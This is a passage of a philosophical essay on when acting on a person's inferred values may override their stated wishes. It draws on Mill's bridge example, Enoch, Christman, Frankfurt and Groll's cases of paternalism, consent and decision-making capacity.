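# Acting on what someone seems to value against what they say they want: autonomy, self-knowledge and authority

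## When a person's words and values seem to disagree

People often act on a belief about what somebody else really wants, even when that person has said something different. Philosophers discuss this mostly under autonomy and paternalism, while doctors and lawyers discuss it under consent and capacity. The best-known example is in John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* (1859). A man is about to cross a bridge that an official or passer-by knows is unsafe, and there is no time to warn him. Mill thought that either of them could seize the man and turn him back "without any real infringement of his liberty", because liberty consists in doing what one desires, and the man does not desire to fall into the river.

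Mill thought seizing the man was acceptable when the accident was certain. If there was merely a danger, he argued, only the man himself could judge whether his reason for crossing was worth the risk, so other people should warn him but not stop him, unless he was a child, delirious, or too excited or absorbed to reflect. Mill used the example to work out how far the state may regulate the sale of poisons. He thought the law may require a warning label, since no buyer can wish not to know that the bottle holds poison. But it should not require a doctor's certificate for every purchase, because that would obstruct people who have good uses for the poison. Certainty matters because a passer-by at a rickety bridge cannot tell a man out for a stroll from a man hurrying to a sick child, who may well want to take the risk.

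### Choice, wish, preference, value and good

Grill, in *Respect for what?*, uses the bridge example to separate two senses of "want", choice and preference. The man clearly chooses to cross, since he acts believing that he could do something else. Grill follows the philosopher Daniel Hausman in understanding a preference as a comparison of alternatives with everything taken into account. This is a state of mind that may or may not show in what a person does. Other distinctions matter when a second person has to decide what to do.

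| Term | Meaning | At the bridge |
|---|---|---|
| Choice | What a person does, believing they could do otherwise | He walks towards the bridge |
| Stated wish | What a person says they want done, whether or not it fits their other attitudes | None in Mill's telling; "let go of me", if he protests |
| Preference | A person's all-things-considered ranking of one option over another | To cross rather than stay, and to stay dry rather than fall; he does not know that the two collide |
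| Informed preference | What a person would prefer if they knew the relevant facts and their preferences were coherent | To stay on the bank |
| Inferred value | Something another party concludes a person cares about, from conduct, history, character or statistics | The rescuer's belief that he cares about staying alive |
| A person's good | What makes that person's life go well for them, however that is to be explained | Presumably, not drowning |

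Mill's example looks easy because the last three rows agree. Suppose instead that the man has come to drown himself. His choice now fits his informed preference and the rescuer's inference is false, though many people would still say that staying on the bank is better for him. The rescuer sees a man walking towards a bridge in both cases, and the inference rests only on the fact that nearly everyone who crosses a bridge wants to reach the other side. Mill's man does not object, but *Hypothetical Consent and the Value(s) of Autonomy* (Enoch, 2017) describes a version in which the traveller actively withholds his consent, so the rescuer must also justify overriding a refusal.

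### Three kinds of mismatch

Grill points out that writers on liberty have usually assumed that people are well informed, that their preferences fit together and don't keep shifting, and that what they do matches what they prefer. If all of that were true, it would hardly matter whether one respected a person's choice or their preference. But these assumptions often fail, and how they fail greatly affects how much evidence an outsider has about what the person prefers.

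In the simplest case, a person asks for the wrong thing because she has a false belief about how to get what she wants. A woman with a nut allergy orders the pesto because she believes this kitchen makes it without nuts. Her friend has just read the menu and knows it contains them. The friend doesn't need a theory of the woman's character to see that the order conflicts with her wish to avoid nuts. When the friend tells her, the woman changes her order, which confirms the friend's inference. If the woman already has her fork in her hand, the friend may reach for the plate first and explain afterwards.

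Cases of weakness of will are harder to judge. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy* gives the example of a smoker who enjoys smoking but does not want to want it. On an influential account by Harry Frankfurt and Gerald Dworkin, the craving is foreign to him because he does not want to have it. If he asks his flatmate on Monday to hide his cigarettes and demands them back on Friday, the two requests conflict, but both are his own, and he made the first because he anticipated the second. It is uncertain whether he has weakened or changed his mind, and whether Monday's request still binds anyone.

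Even if we are confident which of a person's attitudes runs deeper, that may not settle what to do. Enoch describes a Christian Scientist with a deep religious commitment to refusing blood transfusions who gives in and asks for one when he faces death. Enoch finds it clear that the doctors should give him the blood, but is less sure why. Perhaps the patient has very good reasons to go on living, or perhaps he has some authority over the decision, even if it is weak.

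Someone may also be mistaken about what they care about. A retired teacher says that she wants to sell her house and move to the coast, as she and her late husband had always planned. Her daughter notices that she keeps putting off the estate agent, that her week is organised around a choir and two neighbours, and that she uses her husband's phrases when she talks about the sea. The daughter concludes that the move was his dream and that her mother hasn't realised it.

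The daughter may be right, but she has much less evidence than the friend in the restaurant or the flatmate. She has no new fact that would make her mother reconsider, and her mother has never said the opposite on a calmer day. Her mother's conduct could also be explained by grief, dislike of estate agents, or weakness of will, if she does want to go but cannot bring herself to start. Asking her is of limited help, because she will deny the theory whether she is right or mistaken about herself, and if she agrees, she may only be giving way to her daughter. What people say is ordinarily among the best evidence of what they care about, and the daughter's theory requires her to discount it.

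There may also be no settled fact for her to find. Grill, drawing on the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, notes that something as irrelevant as the order of the alternatives can change which one a person prefers. Philosophers also disagree about what makes an attitude deeply someone's own. The usual answer is that the person identifies with it, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003) describes problems with two meanings of "identify". If it means only acknowledging that the attitude is there, an addict can identify with an addiction, and if it means approving of the attitude, people fail to identify with many traits that are clearly theirs. Asking what the person thinks on reflection does not reliably solve the problem, since reflection can itself be rationalisation or self-deception.

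People can easily confuse being mistaken about what one values with valuing something that others think worthless. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism* contrasts a man who jumps from a window believing that he will float gently down with a man who jumps because he thinks it important to be spontaneous. The first man is wrong about what jumping will do, but the second may know perfectly well what he cares about. An onlooker who insists that he "can't really" value spontaneity that much has probably stopped inferring his values and begun to judge them. The teacher's daughter would miss having her mother nearby, so she has a reason to ask herself whether she is inferring her mother's values or judging them.

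### Two senses of autonomy

The usual reason for caring whether an attitude is really one's own is personal autonomy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes this as the capacity to be one's own person and to live by motives that are not the product of manipulation or distortion. It differs from moral autonomy in Kant's sense, which is the capacity to impose the moral law on oneself, and from freedom, which concerns what a person is able to do. Theories of personal autonomy commonly require competence, such as rational thought and self-control, and authenticity, meaning that the desires a person acts on are in some sense their own.

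Enoch argues that "autonomy" covers two concerns: non-alienation, which is living in accord with one's own deep commitments, and sovereignty, which is having the last word on matters that are one's own. In his example, his daughter refuses to pass him the salt at dinner because she is worried about his health. He has no deep commitment to salt, so non-alienation is not at stake. But it is his body and his dinner, so she wrongs him if she still refuses once he has insisted.

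The distinction also explains why guessing what someone would have agreed to sometimes seems sufficient and sometimes seems irrelevant. A correct guess about a person's commitments can meet the concern with non-alienation. On Enoch's view, though, sovereignty depends on the decision the person actually made, not on how they would have decided in other conditions. He allows a small exception for cases like correcting an apparent slip in an absent composer's score, which may respect her sovereignty. If she is present and insists that it is not a slip, someone who changes it anyway might claim to serve her deeper commitments, but not to respect her sovereignty. Mill's traveller is like the absent composer while he knows nothing of the danger, and like the present one if he hears the warning and still walks on.

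### Paternalism and capacity

Paternalism is, broadly, acting for a person's good without treating their will as decisive. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy proposes three conditions: the act interferes with someone's liberty or autonomy, it happens without their consent, and the person interfering does it only because they believe it will benefit the other. Each condition has difficult cases. For example, if a wife hides her sleeping pills because she fears her husband is suicidal, she acts for his good and without his consent, but she does not obviously limit his liberty. Begon reviews rival definitions in *Recent Work on: Paternalism*, some of which define paternalism mainly by its motive, a distrust of the other person's ability to choose well.

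Soft and hard paternalists disagree about whether it can be right to interfere with a voluntary choice. Soft paternalism, as Arneson (1998) formulates it in *Paternalism*, holds that paternalism can be justified only when the person did not choose the restricted action in a substantially voluntary way. A soft paternalist may therefore hold the man back from the bridge to find out whether he knows it is unsafe, but must let him go if he knows and wants to cross, even to kill himself. A hard paternalist thinks that stopping him may still sometimes be right. Some writers use "soft" differently, for any intervention that helps people towards goals they already have. The sense used here is the philosopher Joel Feinberg's, which is more useful for these cases because it requires us to consider the chooser's state before debating their goals.

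According to Begon, Feinberg counted a choice as less than voluntary if the person was under coercion, lacked relevant facts, was emotionally disturbed, reasoned badly or had not thought carefully. The woman ordering pesto clearly meets this standard, while the smoker's case is debatable. The retired teacher does not obviously meet it, because nobody is forcing her, she knows what houses cost, and she has thought about the coast for years. Unless "reasoned badly" includes misjudging what one values, a soft paternalist has no ground for stopping her, even if the daughter's theory is right.

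It is tempting to stretch this reasoning, since few decisions meet all of Feinberg's conditions and he treated voluntariness as a matter of degree. Somebody has to decide how much is enough, and Begon warns that the threshold can reflect existing mistrust of certain groups, or of people inclined to certain choices. Some people also like deciding on impulse and would not want to be protected from it.

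Medicine and law use their own threshold, decision-making capacity, which is the ability to understand, weigh and communicate a particular decision. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision-Making Capacity* treats it as the ability of people to make their own medical decisions. According to that entry, leading accounts divide capacity into understanding the facts, appreciation, reasoning and making a choice, and some add having values to choose by. Under the *Mental Capacity Act 2005*, people in England and Wales are assumed to have capacity until someone establishes otherwise, and they can't be treated as unable to decide merely because their decision is unwise. Capacity is separate from self-knowledge. The man at the bridge may have full capacity and still lack one fact. The teacher also has capacity, but establishing that would not help her daughter work out whether the sea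 was ever her own idea.

### The order of the questions

Anyone in the daughter's position faces several questions. The first is whether the mother is any less in charge of her own life if she is wrong about what she wants, as the daughter supposes. The next is whether the mother's stated wish settles the issue either way. If selling the house is the mother's decision in the way the salt was Enoch's, the daughter may raise her evidence with her mother but may not obstruct the sale, however strong that evidence is. Mill leaned towards this answer partly because he thought that each person knows their own interests best, but someone could reject that claim and still think the house is the mother's to sell.

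Where the wish leaves room for other considerations, the daughter has to say exactly what she is inferring. "She does not want to leave", "she would not want to if she thought it through" and "she would be happier here" are different claims, and the postponed appointments with the estate agent may support one without supporting the others. Only then can she ask how reliable the inference is, and whether her own wish to keep her mother close has influenced it. She then has to find the mildest response that would be adequate if she were right. At the bridge, where there were only seconds to act, that was a hand on the man's arm. A house takes months to sell, so the daughter could begin by asking her mother what she would miss.

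## Does autonomy require knowing one's own good?

The retired teacher's daughter thinks her mother is wrong about what she wants. Even if the daughter is right, it doesn't follow that her mother has lost control of her life. Whether she has depends on what self-knowledge autonomy requires, if any. The teacher might not know what she wants (whether she still wishes to live by the sea), why she wants it (because it was her husband's dream), or what is good for her (whether she would be happy there). She could easily know some of these and not others. For example, she may know that she wants to go and that she got the idea from her husband, but still be wrong to think she will like it.

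Philosophers have described people who lack each kind of knowledge. Christman, in *Autonomy, Self-Knowledge, and Liberal Legitimacy*, imagines a revolutionary who is devoted to her cause only because captors once kidnapped and tortured her, though she no longer remembers it. She knows what she wants but not why. Christman also discusses the hero of Thomas Hardy's novel *Jude the Obscure*, who loves his cousin Sue but thinks he feels only a friend's concern for her, and so does not know what he wants. Knutzen (2020), in *A Reason-First Approach to Personal Autonomy*, describes a smoker who knows the risk to her health but has no idea what is good for her and does not realize that the risk gives her a reason to stop.

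Self-knowledge is clearly not enough for autonomy. An addict may know exactly how his craving is harming his life and still be unable to resist it. Whether self-knowledge is necessary is more contested, and the main accounts differ in how much they require.

| Account | What makes an attitude a person's own | What she has to know |
|---|---|---|
| Endorsement | She approves of it, or accepts it on reflection | What she wants, at least well enough to take sides |
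| Non-alienation | She would not feel alienated from it if she reflected on how it arose | Very little; the reason she wants it matters only through how she would react to learning it |
| Reasons-responsiveness | She is able to recognise good reasons and act on them | Not necessarily what is good for her, but she must be able to find out |
| Making up one's mind | It follows her own view of the reasons for it | What she wants, which she knows by deciding |
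| Freedom from injustice | Injustice against her did not shape it | Nothing, though knowing why she wants it may help her to make it her own |

None of these accounts makes knowing one's own good a condition of the ordinary autonomy that most adults have. The reasons-responsive account comes closest.

### Endorsing one's desires

Frankfurt compared two addicts who both want a drug. One is content to want it, while the other wishes that he didn't and that the craving would not move him to act. Frankfurt called wanting a particular desire to lead to action a "second-order volition". He thought the willing addict's craving, unlike the unwilling addict's, is his own because he has such a volition in its favour. The willing addict's craving can be his own even if he does not know where it came from or whether the drug is good for him.

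Gerald Dworkin, in a definition Knutzen quotes, describes autonomy as a capacity to reflect critically on one's preferences and to accept them or try to change them in light of higher-order values. He also required "procedural independence", meaning that coercion and manipulation did not produce the choice. If the revolutionary is wholeheartedly devoted to her cause, she passes Frankfurt's test, but the torture counts against her autonomy on Dworkin's, whether or not she ever finds out about it. Christman objects that a mere capacity to reflect is too weak a requirement, because someone might never use it and so keep traits that she would reject if she thought about them.

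Jude is a problem for both versions. He is still married to Arabella, though they live apart, and his Christian upbringing has taught him to believe that he owes her fidelity. When he reflects, he disapproves of loving Sue and explains the feeling away. If approval on reflection shows what is really his, then his love for Sue is not really his, and he is most himself when he denies it. Yet he breaks into a cold sweat at the thought of Sue leaving and is jealous when he sees her with another man. The rest of the novel confirms that he loves her, so he is wrong about himself when he reflects.

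It is also unclear why a desire about one's desires should have special authority. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that manipulation or oppression can taint these higher-level judgements as easily as any others. If each one needs approval from a level above, the demand for approval never ends. O'Shea's *Autonomy and Orthonomy* sets out a similar objection by Philip Pettit and Michael Smith, who argue that a second-order desire may be just a hang-up or the result of conditioning. Someone may want to want to be a missionary because of a whim or pressure from her religious community. Her desires would then be in harmony, but that alone does not show that she is governing herself.

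### Christman's test

Christman responds to this difficulty by asking whether the person would feel deeply alienated from the attitude if she reflected on how she came to have it. By alienation he means experiencing an attitude or trait as a constraint from outside, and wanting to reject it and resist its effects. Mild regret is not enough, so someone who is wryly resigned to her bad temper is not alienated from it. The reflection is piecemeal, so nobody has to judge their whole character at once.

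The person must also be able to change the traits she feels alienated from, so an unwilling addict does not count as autonomous. And her reflection must be free of influences that would determine its result in advance, such as drugs, intimidation, or an education that left her little chance to question what she was taught.

If the revolutionary would disavow her cause on learning about the torture, her autonomy is already in doubt, even though she feels no conflict now. If she would be horrified by the torture but still want to fight for the cause, she passes, because the test concerns her attitude to the trait in light of its origin. Christman gives the example of someone who thinks his upbringing was too restrictive but accepts the way he turned out. This weakens the daughter's case considerably. She may be right that the sea was her father's idea, but many people pick up their ambitions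 from someone they love. Her mother's wish to move is her own unless knowing where it came from would make her want to be rid of it.

Christman says explicitly that a person can pass the test without accurate self-knowledge, but he does require minimal consistency. Someone who acts on one desire and then on its opposite, without admitting that they conflict, is not competent to deliberate and so is not autonomous. A person still meets this standard if she is openly torn or changes her mind for a reason.

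The test works less well for Jude. If he reflects as he actually is, he feels alienated from his love, and the test gives the same wrong answer as the endorsement theories. We might reply that his upbringing distorts his reflection and ask how he would feel without that distortion. But everyone reflects with learned habits, and it is hard to say which habits to discount. Christman himself says this condition needs refining, because people's self-reflection is systematically distorted. His main reply to cases like Jude's is that accurate reflection matters less than critics suppose, at least in politics.

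### Responding to good reasons

Other philosophers object that endorsement leaves out whether a person has good reasons for what she wants. Pettit and Smith proposed replacing autonomy, or self-rule, with "orthonomy", or right rule. O'Shea distinguishes two forms of it. In the narrow form, a person's desires follow her own conclusions about what is worth doing, so she is free of weakness of will, compulsion and whim. In the broad form, those conclusions must also respond to good reasons. O'Shea argues that broad orthonomy is part of autonomy, not a rival to it, because people who merely follow the desires they happen to have are not governing themselves.

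Knutzen supports this kind of view by comparing facts with values. Most philosophers accept that a person who lacks important facts, like Mill's traveller, is less autonomous. Knutzen's smoker has the facts but cannot see that they give her a reason to do anything, and she seems just as blind. The philosopher Suzy Killmister thinks that ignorance of facts reduces autonomy but ignorance of values does not. Anyone who holds this view needs to explain the difference.

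This is a good argument about people who cannot see any value in health, but there are few of them. Most smokers know that health is worth having and smoke anyway, because they enjoy smoking or find it hard to stop. An onlooker who says a smoker cannot see her own good may only mean that, unlike him, she ranks pleasure above safety.

Christman objects that views of this kind reduce autonomy to clear thinking, set a standard that nobody would meet all the time, and leave the self out of self-government. O'Shea replies that emotions can also make us aware of reasons, so the view is not just about thinking. He accepts that the standard is demanding, but he is describing an ideal of character that people achieve to different degrees. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy similarly separates basic autonomy, which most adults must turn out to have, from ideal autonomy, which perhaps nobody has.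 O'Shea answers the third objection by saying that the ability to recognise reasons is one of a person's own central capacities, even though she doesn't invent the reasons.

O'Shea concedes that reason can tyrannise over the rest of a person. He borrows this point from Friedrich Schiller, who thought that someone who merely suppresses his feelings is not fully free. It applies well to Jude, whose sense of duty suppresses his love without changing it. If emotions can respond to reasons, Jude's cold sweats may be a better guide to what matters than his reflection is. But this conclusion assumes that loving Sue is good for him, and other people in the novel's world would disagree.

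On this view, the revolutionary may be autonomous if her cause is just and the torture left her able to weigh the reasons for and against it. On Christman's test she would not be, because she would disavow the cause if she learned how she came to it.

In *The Trouble with Formal Views of Autonomy* (2020), Knutzen also asks whether autonomy requires the ability to respond to reasons or success in doing so. If it required success, only wise people would be autonomous, and nobody could autonomously make a bad choice. Knutzen therefore follows the nineteenth-century philosopher T. H. Green in recognising two kinds of freedom. The first makes people responsible for their choices, and it requires only the ability, even if they use it badly. The second is an achievement, which a person has only if she recognises what is worth doing and does it. Only the second requires knowing one's own good, so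 a person without that knowledge can still be responsible for her life and entitled to run it.

### Making up one's mind

Richard Moran's *Authority and Estrangement* (2001) is about a different question, which is how people know their own attitudes. If someone asks whether you think it will rain, you answer by considering the weather rather than examining your own mind. Moran thought that we ordinarily know our intentions and many of our other attitudes in a similar way, by considering what there is reason to do or feel. He contrasted this with a patient in therapy who learns, by interpreting evidence about herself, that she is angry with a dead parent for abandoning her. Even if her evidence is excellent, she knows about her anger much as she might know about somebody else's, and Moran regarded this as a form of estrangement.

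On this view, a person has authority over her attitudes because they are hers to settle, not because she observes herself better than anyone else does. When the daughter asks whether her mother wants to move, she is inviting her mother to decide. Even if evidence about her mother's habits made the daughter much better at predicting what her mother will do, it would not let her make that decision in her mother's place.

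But sometimes an attitude doesn't follow the decision. Jude concludes that what he feels for Sue is friendship, but he goes on sweating, so his authority over the feeling has failed. It can also be hard to tell whether someone has made a decision or invented a story. In *Autonomy* (2021), the philosopher Beate Roessler discusses John Rainborough, a civil servant in Iris Murdoch's novel *The Flight from the Enchanter* who has become engaged without quite knowing how. He keeps putting off telephoning his fiancée while telling himself that marriage is just what he needs and that he knew it all along. Roessler sees this as rationalisation after the event, since the decisions and desires he describes are not entirely his own.

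The teacher may be doing the same when she puts off the estate agent, although her delay could have other explanations. Moran's account does not help much with the revolutionary either. She can sincerely explain why she supports her cause, so she has the authority he describes. But his account concerns how she knows her commitment, and we are worried about how she came to have it.

### Preferences that injustice has shaped

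Some preferences raise this worry even when the person would be content to learn where they came from. Enoch (2020), in *False Consciousness for Liberals, Part I*, discusses a woman in a highly conservative society who goes hungry so that her husband and sons can eat more than they need. She prefers this and approves of her preference. Frankfurt's theory would count her as autonomous, and Enoch thinks Christman's would too if the oppression is deep enough. Enoch takes her lack of inner conflict as a sign of how thoroughly the oppression has worked. Christman could reply that her education prevented her from questioning the custom. That reply might cover many cases, but not the case of a woman who has thought about the custom and accepts it.

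Philosophers often call such preferences "adaptive", meaning that the person has adjusted them to what is available. Enoch uses the term narrowly. Suppose a teenager wants to be a composer, discovers that she lacks the talent, and takes up philosophy instead. If she is just choosing the best option left, her preferences have not changed. They are adaptive only if she persuades herself that she would choose philosophy even if she could write great music. Enoch thinks this is somewhat irrational, because she is responding to the frustration of wanting something she can't have and not to the merits of the two careers. He does not think this irrationality makes the preference any less her own.

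On his account, a preference is less autonomous if an injustice against the person shaped it. He rejects the idea that some preferences are too harmful for anyone to hold autonomously. A woman who goes hungry for her husband out of love, in a place where nobody expects it of her, might be acting autonomously. And if someone used unjust means to give a person better preferences, those preferences would not be autonomous.

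The injustice also has to shape the preference in the right way. Enoch imagines a man whose kidnapper keeps him for years in a room with a piano, and who still loves playing after his release. The kidnapping is part of how he came to love the piano, but its injustice had little to do with that love. The revolutionary is different, because torture made her devoted. Enoch admits that he has no precise account of the right way, and relies on our ability to recognise the odd cases.

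On this account, the revolutionary lacks autonomy to some degree however she would react to learning about her past, whereas for Christman her reaction decides whether she is autonomous. Enoch does allow that people can make such a preference their own, but this may require them to understand what the injustice did to them and endorse the preference in light of it. So she may need to know about her past to be autonomous, though she could have been autonomous without that knowledge if her past had been ordinary.

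Enoch says repeatedly that none of this is a reason to interfere. He concludes that one of the usual reasons against interfering is weaker or absent, because protecting the preference does not protect a life lived by the person's own commitments. The person's claim to have the last word is a separate matter. Outsiders also run a serious risk of mistaking a sensible choice for an adapted one. Enoch discusses a Mormon woman who agrees to become a man's third wife. There may be nothing wrong with her preferences if every other option in her community is worse, and preventing the marriage would then take away her best option. Outsiders will often struggle to tell whether a choice is sensible or adapted, and finding out may require inquiries too intrusive to justify.

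### Speaking for oneself without knowing best

Christman accepts that people often misread their own motives and emotions. He argues that this weakens the case for letting them speak for their own values less than it seems to, because there are two different reasons for doing so. A person has epistemic authority if she speaks for herself because she knows herself best, which makes sense only if there is a settled truth about her values and she is in the best position to know it. She has normative authority if the role of speaking for her values is hers, however well she knows them, much as the captain of a cricket team calls the toss without having to be the team's best guesser.

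The kind of authority people need depends on why we are asking them what they value. Christman contrasts two traditions in liberal political thought. In the one he associates with Hobbes, the state exists to help people satisfy their interests, and they can be wrong about what those are. Poor self-knowledge is a serious problem in this tradition because it gives the state bad information. In the one he associates with Kant, political principles are valid for people only if they can embrace them as their own. Citizens may be wrong about what moves them, but asking what they value isn't meant to measure something inside them, and in Christman's words, "you always get to speak for yourself on such matters". If someone misdescribes her attitudes in a public debate, she still has to answer for the position she stated.

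Christman is defending a claim about political legitimacy, which does not automatically apply to a hospital or a family. The claim relies on the idea that no value is valid for a person unless she endorses it. That is plausible for principles of justice, but whether the teacher will be lonely by the sea is a matter of fact, and she could be wrong about it. Even in those settings, though, proving someone wrong about herself undermines only one of the two reasons for listening to her, so the daughter's evidence, however good, does not remove the other.

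### Can someone else claim to know the result?

Christman's test concerns what a person would feel if she reflected, and she may never do so. This seems to let other people judge the result for her. An old comrade who saw the kidnapping knows more about the revolutionary's past than she does. He might say that she would disavow the cause if she knew about the kidnapping, and that he is therefore not opposing anything she really values. Christman calls the test "purely subjective" because it takes the person's own point of view. The person's own reaction is therefore the one that counts, but someone else can still predict it, occasionally correctly.

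The comrade knows what happened to her, but he has to guess how she would respond to learning it. People can disapprove of what formed them and still keep the result, as the man with the strict upbringing shows. The comrade may also be tempted to imagine how he would feel in her place. The obvious way to find out is to tell her, if she can bear to hear it, and see what she does.

Even this test is imperfect, because reflection can change the commitment it examines. In Christman's example, a woman announces at breakfast that she has been reconsidering the value of her relationship. Her partner is likely to be shaken even if she has decided that she is more committed than ever, and critics of reflection think something similar happens inside one person's mind. If the revolutionary wavers after hearing about the torture, she may have discovered that the cause was never hers, or the shock may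 have damaged a commitment that was truly her own.

The greater danger is that the comrade will not accept her answer. If she hears the whole story and stays, he can say that the torture is still distorting her judgement. He can cite Christman's condition about distorted reflection, and sometimes he will be right. But he needs evidence of distortion other than her disagreement with him, or nothing she says could count against his theory. He can check himself by deciding, before he speaks to her, what response would change his mind. If he is right, he has learned something about her autonomy, but he has not gained the standing to speak for her, because on Christman's view that standing does not depend on who knows her best.

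### Does the reasons-based view license interference?

Theories that tie autonomy to good reasons seem to make interference easier to justify. If someone doesn't know her own good, people who want to override her can say that doing so takes away none of her autonomy. Isaiah Berlin feared that rulers would use this kind of argument to coerce people in the name of their "rational" selves. O'Shea leaves the issue aside because he is concerned with an ideal of character, not the limits of state power.

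Knutzen answers the charge by arguing that the right to make one's own choices belongs to anyone who can respond to reasons, however well or badly they do it. A smoker who can weigh the risk keeps that right when she weighs it badly. The ability only has to reach a threshold, which can be fairly low, and everyone above it has the same right even though some reason better than others. Knutzen points out that anyone who believes in equality has to ignore some differences of this sort. The state, at least, may even have a duty not to look at them too closely, an idea Knutzen takes from the philosopher Ian Carter, who calls it "opacity respect".

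There are also practical reasons for restraint. Doctors may do better to rely on simple, procedural tests of capacity than to judge whether a patient grasps what is truly valuable. Some patients who lack that ability will pass such tests, but people who judge others' values disagree, make mistakes and sometimes abuse their power. Knutzen adds that defining autonomy does not settle who may promote it, so the state may have no right to try to improve its citizens' choices.

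Knutzen also argues that the reasons-based view explains the case against paternalism better than its rivals do. Because a person's welfare matters, it is not obvious that others must let her make a ruinous choice just because it is authentically hers. It makes more sense that they should let her if she is responsible for the choice, and it is hard to see how she could be responsible if she were unable to recognise the reasons for and against it.

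These replies work only if most adults have the ability. Knutzen accepts that if most adults lacked it, there would be no objection in principle to treating them like children, only practical obstacles. The replies also shift the argument to whether a particular person reaches the threshold. A relative who thinks a choice is bad enough may treat it as proof that the person cannot recognise reasons. English law forbids that inference, and it would bring back the requirement to choose well, which Knutzen rejects. The teacher can say what she would gain and lose by moving, and she can change her plans if she learns something new. On the reasons-based view, that is enough to make the choice hers, even if her daughter is right that she will regret it.

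## Deciding whether a stated wish settles the matter

When the teacher says that she wants to sell her house, her daughter can treat this as a decision, which she may argue against but not obstruct. Or she can treat it as evidence about what would be good for her mother, and weigh it alongside the choir, the neighbours and the postponed appointments. She might help with the sale either way, but the philosopher Daniel Groll (2012) argues in *Paternalism, Respect, and the Will* that how she treats her mother's wish still matters.

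### Bob and Carl

Groll compares two hospital patients. Bob has had a stroke and will not get enough nutrition to survive unless surgeons put a feeding tube into his stomach. He understands that the operation carries little risk and would do him a lot of good, but he refuses because he does not think it is worth the risk. Groll assumes everyone will agree that Bob's doctor may try to change his mind but must not operate.

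Carl needs the same tube and refuses it just as firmly. He is confused about where he is and why, doesn't understand the risks and benefits, and has wild suspicions about his doctor. He has never been able to make such decisions, so he has left no instructions, and a surrogate has to decide for him. Suppose the surrogate decides against the tube because Carl so clearly doesn't want it. She and Bob's doctor could then give the same explanation, that the patient needs the tube but insists he doesn't want it.

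Groll thinks this explanation hides an important difference. Bob's refusal is an order that only he has the authority to give. It is "structurally decisive", meaning that it settles what the doctor must do and that she must leave what is good for Bob out of her decision. Carl's refusal can be at most "substantially decisive". It is one of the facts that bear on what is good for him, and it prevails only if it outweighs the others.

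Groll takes the idea of excluding a consideration, rather than outweighing it, partly from the philosopher Joseph Raz. *Paternalism and Exclusion* (van Oosterum, 2024) retells Raz's example of a banker, Ann, who has to decide about an investment at the end of an exhausting day. Her tiredness is a reason not to act on her own view of the investment's merits, but it does not count for or against the investment itself. Bob's refusal is similar, since it is not a medical argument against the tube.

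Groll also contrasts orders with testimony. An order can give you a reason to carry it out even when you know that doing so will do no good, whereas testimony gives you no reason to believe a claim you know is false. This contrast is close to Christman's distinction between epistemic and normative authority.

Carl's wish still matters. Forcing an operation on him could be traumatic, and a treatment that needs his continuing cooperation, such as dialysis, may do more harm than good if he resists it. Groll suggests that getting his way may also be good for Carl in itself. Someone can understand too little to make medical decisions and still have a fairly coherent idea of how he wants to live. At hospital case conferences, Groll heard some clinicians say that the present wishes of patients like Carl did not matter at all, while others spoke of respecting their autonomy as if they were Bob. He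 thinks both groups were partly right, because Carl has no right to the last word but getting his way can be part of what is good for him. English law likewise requires whoever decides for such a patient to consider his wishes.

Godwin's *Children's Capacities and Paternalism* (2020) raises a difficulty for any line of this kind. If adults may overrule children to protect them from the results of bad choices, it is unclear why they may not overrule other adults whose choices have the same results. The tube would keep Bob alive just as it would keep Carl alive, so whatever protects Bob from being overruled must be something other than the outcome.

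### "I have decided"

Groll imagines that Bob's doctor follows his wish not to have surgery, and does so because it is his wish. The doctor counts the wish as part of Bob's good, and it tips the balance against surgery. She tells him that she has decided against surgery because he doesn't want it. Bob is upset and replies that it was not her decision to make.

Bob gets what he asked for, but only because the doctor's calculation came out his way. If the operation had been more beneficial, or if he had minded it less, the same reasoning would have led her to operate. She will presumably calculate again if his condition changes, so he cannot rely on her agreement as he could if she accepted that the decision was his. Groll's own objection is that she fails to respect Bob's will simply by giving it the wrong role in her deliberation, whether or not Bob can rely on her agreement.

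Many definitions of paternalism require someone to act against another person's will, so they miss some cases. Groll proposes instead that people act paternalistically when they act for someone's good without treating that person's will as structurally decisive. In his example, Sabina secretly pays down her friend Ernest's debt. If it has never occurred to Ernest that anyone might do this, Sabina is not acting against his will, but she still seems to be acting paternalistically. Even if he was secretly hoping for her help, she never considered what he wanted, so she did what he wanted only by luck. We therefore cannot tell whether someone respected a wish just by comparing the wish with what happened.

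By this definition, Carl's surrogate acts paternalistically whatever she decides. Groll accepts this, because he does not think all paternalism is wrong. He then has to explain why the doctor wrongs Bob but the surrogate does not wrong Carl.

### Eleanor and Zella

Groll's first explanation is that paternalism is wrong when it disregards a will that has authority over the matter. Bob has authority over his medical treatment and Carl does not. This explanation works well for hospital cases, but Groll tests it on a company canteen.

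In Groll's example, Eleanor owns a large company and considers banning trans fats from its canteen, purely for her employees' good. She surveys them, and they unanimously oppose the ban, though they have no particularly good reasons. She introduces it anyway. Groll expects many readers to object, even though the canteen is hers. He would see nothing wrong with the ban if she had wanted to reduce the company's health-care costs, so the employees have no general right to trans fats. Any right they have here must be a right that she not decide solely for their good. Such a right would also explain why a patient such as Bob can refuse surgery but cannot necessarily demand it, since a doctor may have reasons for declining that are unrelated to Bob's good.

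Zella owns a similar company, but her employees petition her to ban trans fats because they think a ban would be good for them. They persuade her, and she agrees. She gives their wish a lot of weight, but she does not think she needs their permission. If all competent adults have authority over decisions that others make solely for their good, Zella wrongs her employees just as Eleanor wrongs hers, but Groll thinks Zella does nothing wrong.

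He therefore offers a second explanation, the "sound judgement" account, which depends on the paternalist's attitude. On this account, paternalism towards someone with an intact will is wrong if it rests partly on the belief that the person will probably fail to use their capacity for sound judgement. Eleanor believes this about her employees, but Zella does not. Carl's surrogate also thinks his judgement is poor, but Carl lacks the capacity altogether, so he is not failing to use it.

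Zella may be less innocent than Groll supposes. She trusts her employees' judgement on a question where they agree with her, and we don't know what she would have done if they had petitioned for more doughnuts. If she would have overruled them, she is much like Eleanor, except that her staff happened to agree with her. Groll notes that some readers will object to Zella acting as a benevolent overseer. If they are right, the first explanation would apply to both women.

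Groll ends the paper with two open questions. The first is what it means to have a capacity without exercising it. It can be hard to judge at a bedside whether a patient is in this position, since a terrified patient who cannot follow an explanation might be more like Bob or more like Carl. The second is why paternalism should be wrong when the paternalist is right that the other person is about to choose badly. Groll calls this a hard question and says answering it would require an account of what is valuable about autonomy.

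### A right over one's own good

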